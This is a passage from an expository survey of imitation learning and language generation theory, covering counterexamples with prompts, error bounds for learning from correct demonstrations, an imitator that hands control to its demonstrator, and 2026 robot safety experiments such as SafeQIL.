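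Prompts also remove the guarantee that a fixed number of examples is enough for a finite collection of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with two languages over the letters a and b. Both contain every string that begins with a. One also contains the odd-length strings that begin with b, and the other contains the even-length ones. Without prompts, a learner can output strings that begin with a and never err. But if there are prompts, the adversary can show any number of examples that begin with a and then give the prompt b. The learner must then choose between an odd-length and an even-length string with no evidence about which is correct.

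An ordinary generator can keep to strings it can tell are in K, but an imitator must act in whatever situation it meets. Demonstrations of driving on dry roads may not show what is safe on ice, no matter how many there are. Butoi and Cotterell prove uniform bounds for finite collections of languages with prompts. They reformulate the task because the example with two languages rules out any such bound in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version.

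### A finite number of demonstrations

The adversary in that example wins by withholding a kind of situation until the learner has to act in it. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, both in training and afterwards. The situations are questions, each of which may have many correct answers. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and has a finite list of rules, one of which specifies the correct answers to every question.

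In the first setting, an adversary chooses the questions. At each step the learner answers, then sees a correct answer, but is never told whether its own was right. With a million possible rules, a learner that always gives the answer accepted by the most rules that fit the data may make about half a million errors. The weighting method described earlier makes at most 19. Kleinberg and colleagues bounded the errors of a language generator by reducing language generation to this problem.

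When the questions are random, Joshi and colleagues turn the bound on errors into an error rate. With a million rules, about 38,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner answers at least 99% of new questions correctly. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules and doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. Unlike t*, this number can be calculated before training.

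The guarantee applies to the average error rate over situations like those in training. An imitator could make a disastrous mistake every time a one-in-a-million situation arose, and this would add only 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate. The demonstrations would probably not include that situation either, since 38,000 random draws have about a 96% chance of missing it.

Joshi and colleagues also show that imitation can fail with only two possible rules. One accepts only the answer 0 to every question, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. If the first rule is true, every demonstrated answer is 0, which also fits the second rule. A learner that picks any rule consistent with the data may therefore choose the second and answer 1 to a new question. Closure again prevents this overgeneralisation, because 0 is correct under both rules.

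The same problem affects maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a language model to demonstrations. It chooses the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the available policies include every way of choosing among answers that one of the rules accepts, the data don't determine what the chosen policy does on new questions.

Maximum likelihood can still fail when the policies are limited to those that choose uniformly among a rule's accepted answers. Suppose the true rule accepts 100 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 99, and they have only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives that answer, its probability is 1/99 under the false rule and 1/100 under the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule, and the resulting policy answers wrongly 98 times out of 99. These examples show that fitting the demonstrations well doesn't guarantee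 correct behaviour, but they don't show how often a trained network would fail in this way.

Later work confirms that intersections are central. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that when no question has more than ℓ correct answers, what a learner can learn from demonstrations depends on the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 rules. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) analyses learners that find out whether each answer was right separately from those that don't. An imitator that only watches demonstrations belongs to the second group.

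### Handing over to the demonstrator

An imitator with no provably safe option could ask for help, which the original game doesn't allow. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that can ask for help. It learns while acting in a world that never resets, so it cannot count on starting over after a mistake such as crashing a car.

The imitator starts with a countable list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior probability for each, which it updates as it watches the demonstrator. At each step, it considers the few most probable policies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

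Suppose the imitator considers two policies plausible. Policy A brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while policy B brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates with probability 0.4. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3. If either policy never accelerated, the imitator would never accelerate on its own. This is a probabilistic form of closure, since the imitator acts on its own only in ways that every plausible policy allows.

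Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero, although the requests may never stop entirely. They also prove that, with high probability, the demonstrator's true policy always remains among those the imitator considers plausible. As long as it does, the imitator has zero probability of causing anything the demonstrator would never cause.

The result is much weaker for events that the demonstrator causes only rarely. In the example, if A is the true policy, the car accelerates with probability 0.13 instead of 0.1, because the demonstrator also accelerates in a tenth of the cases handed over. Such differences can compound over many steps. Cohen and colleagues bound the total effect, but the bound is extremely loose. Suppose there are two actions, the true policy has a prior probability of 1/10, and the settings keep this policy under consideration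 with probability at least 99%. Over 1,000 steps, the bound gives no useful limit on an event's probability unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below one in 10^200,000.

In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than this bound suggests. It chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly departed from their tastes, and it had about half a million candidate policies for doing so. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant.

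The true policy was on the list in that simulation, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible", meaning the list will often lack the true policy. The method also needs a demonstrator who can take over before any harm occurs, and it preserves the demonstrator's faults.

### Experiments with demonstrations

Two experiments from 2026 test how safely machines behave after learning from demonstrations. Neither group derived its system from the theorems about generation, so the results don't test those theorems.

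Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trained simulated robots on four tasks with hazards from the Safety-Gymnasium collection. For each task, a person controlled the robot from a keyboard and gave 40 demonstrations that broke no safety rule. Under their method, SafeQIL, the robot also practises by itself and receives a reward for progress on the task, but the method is never given the score that the simulator assigns to unsafe behaviour. Instead, SafeQIL estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. It penalises unfamiliar states and tries to keep their estimated value below that of the nearest demonstrated state.

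The table gives the average reward and, after the slash, the average safety cost. SAC is a standard learning algorithm that optimizes reward without any safety constraint. VICRL is an earlier method that infers the safety constraints from the demonstrations.

| Task | Human | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
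| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but never to zero. On three of the four tasks it also earned much less reward than the human, so its remaining violations didn't lead to better performance. On the button task its cost varied so much between the three training runs that the standard deviation, 73, exceeded the average.

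SafeQIL assumes that states resembling the demonstrations are safe. This assumption determines which new behaviours the demonstrations support, as the list of candidates does in the theorems. But resemblance isn't guaranteed to match the simulator's safety rules. SafeQIL is also trained to increase reward, which can lead it towards unfamiliar states, whereas generation in the limit doesn't favour one valid output over another.

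Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, tried to keep a robot arm close to the positions it had been shown in demonstrations. Starting from those positions, they mapped nearby ones from which the arm's camera could see the goal and its vision system could recognise it. A recovery controller then adjusted the arm's movements to keep it inside this region. On a real robot in an uncluttered setting, one learned policy completed its task in about 60% of attempts without the controller and about 86% with it.

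Ahmed and colleagues define safety as reaching the policy's best achievable success rate, so a policy can meet their definition and still fail regularly. Their measure doesn't record whether the failed attempts did any harm.
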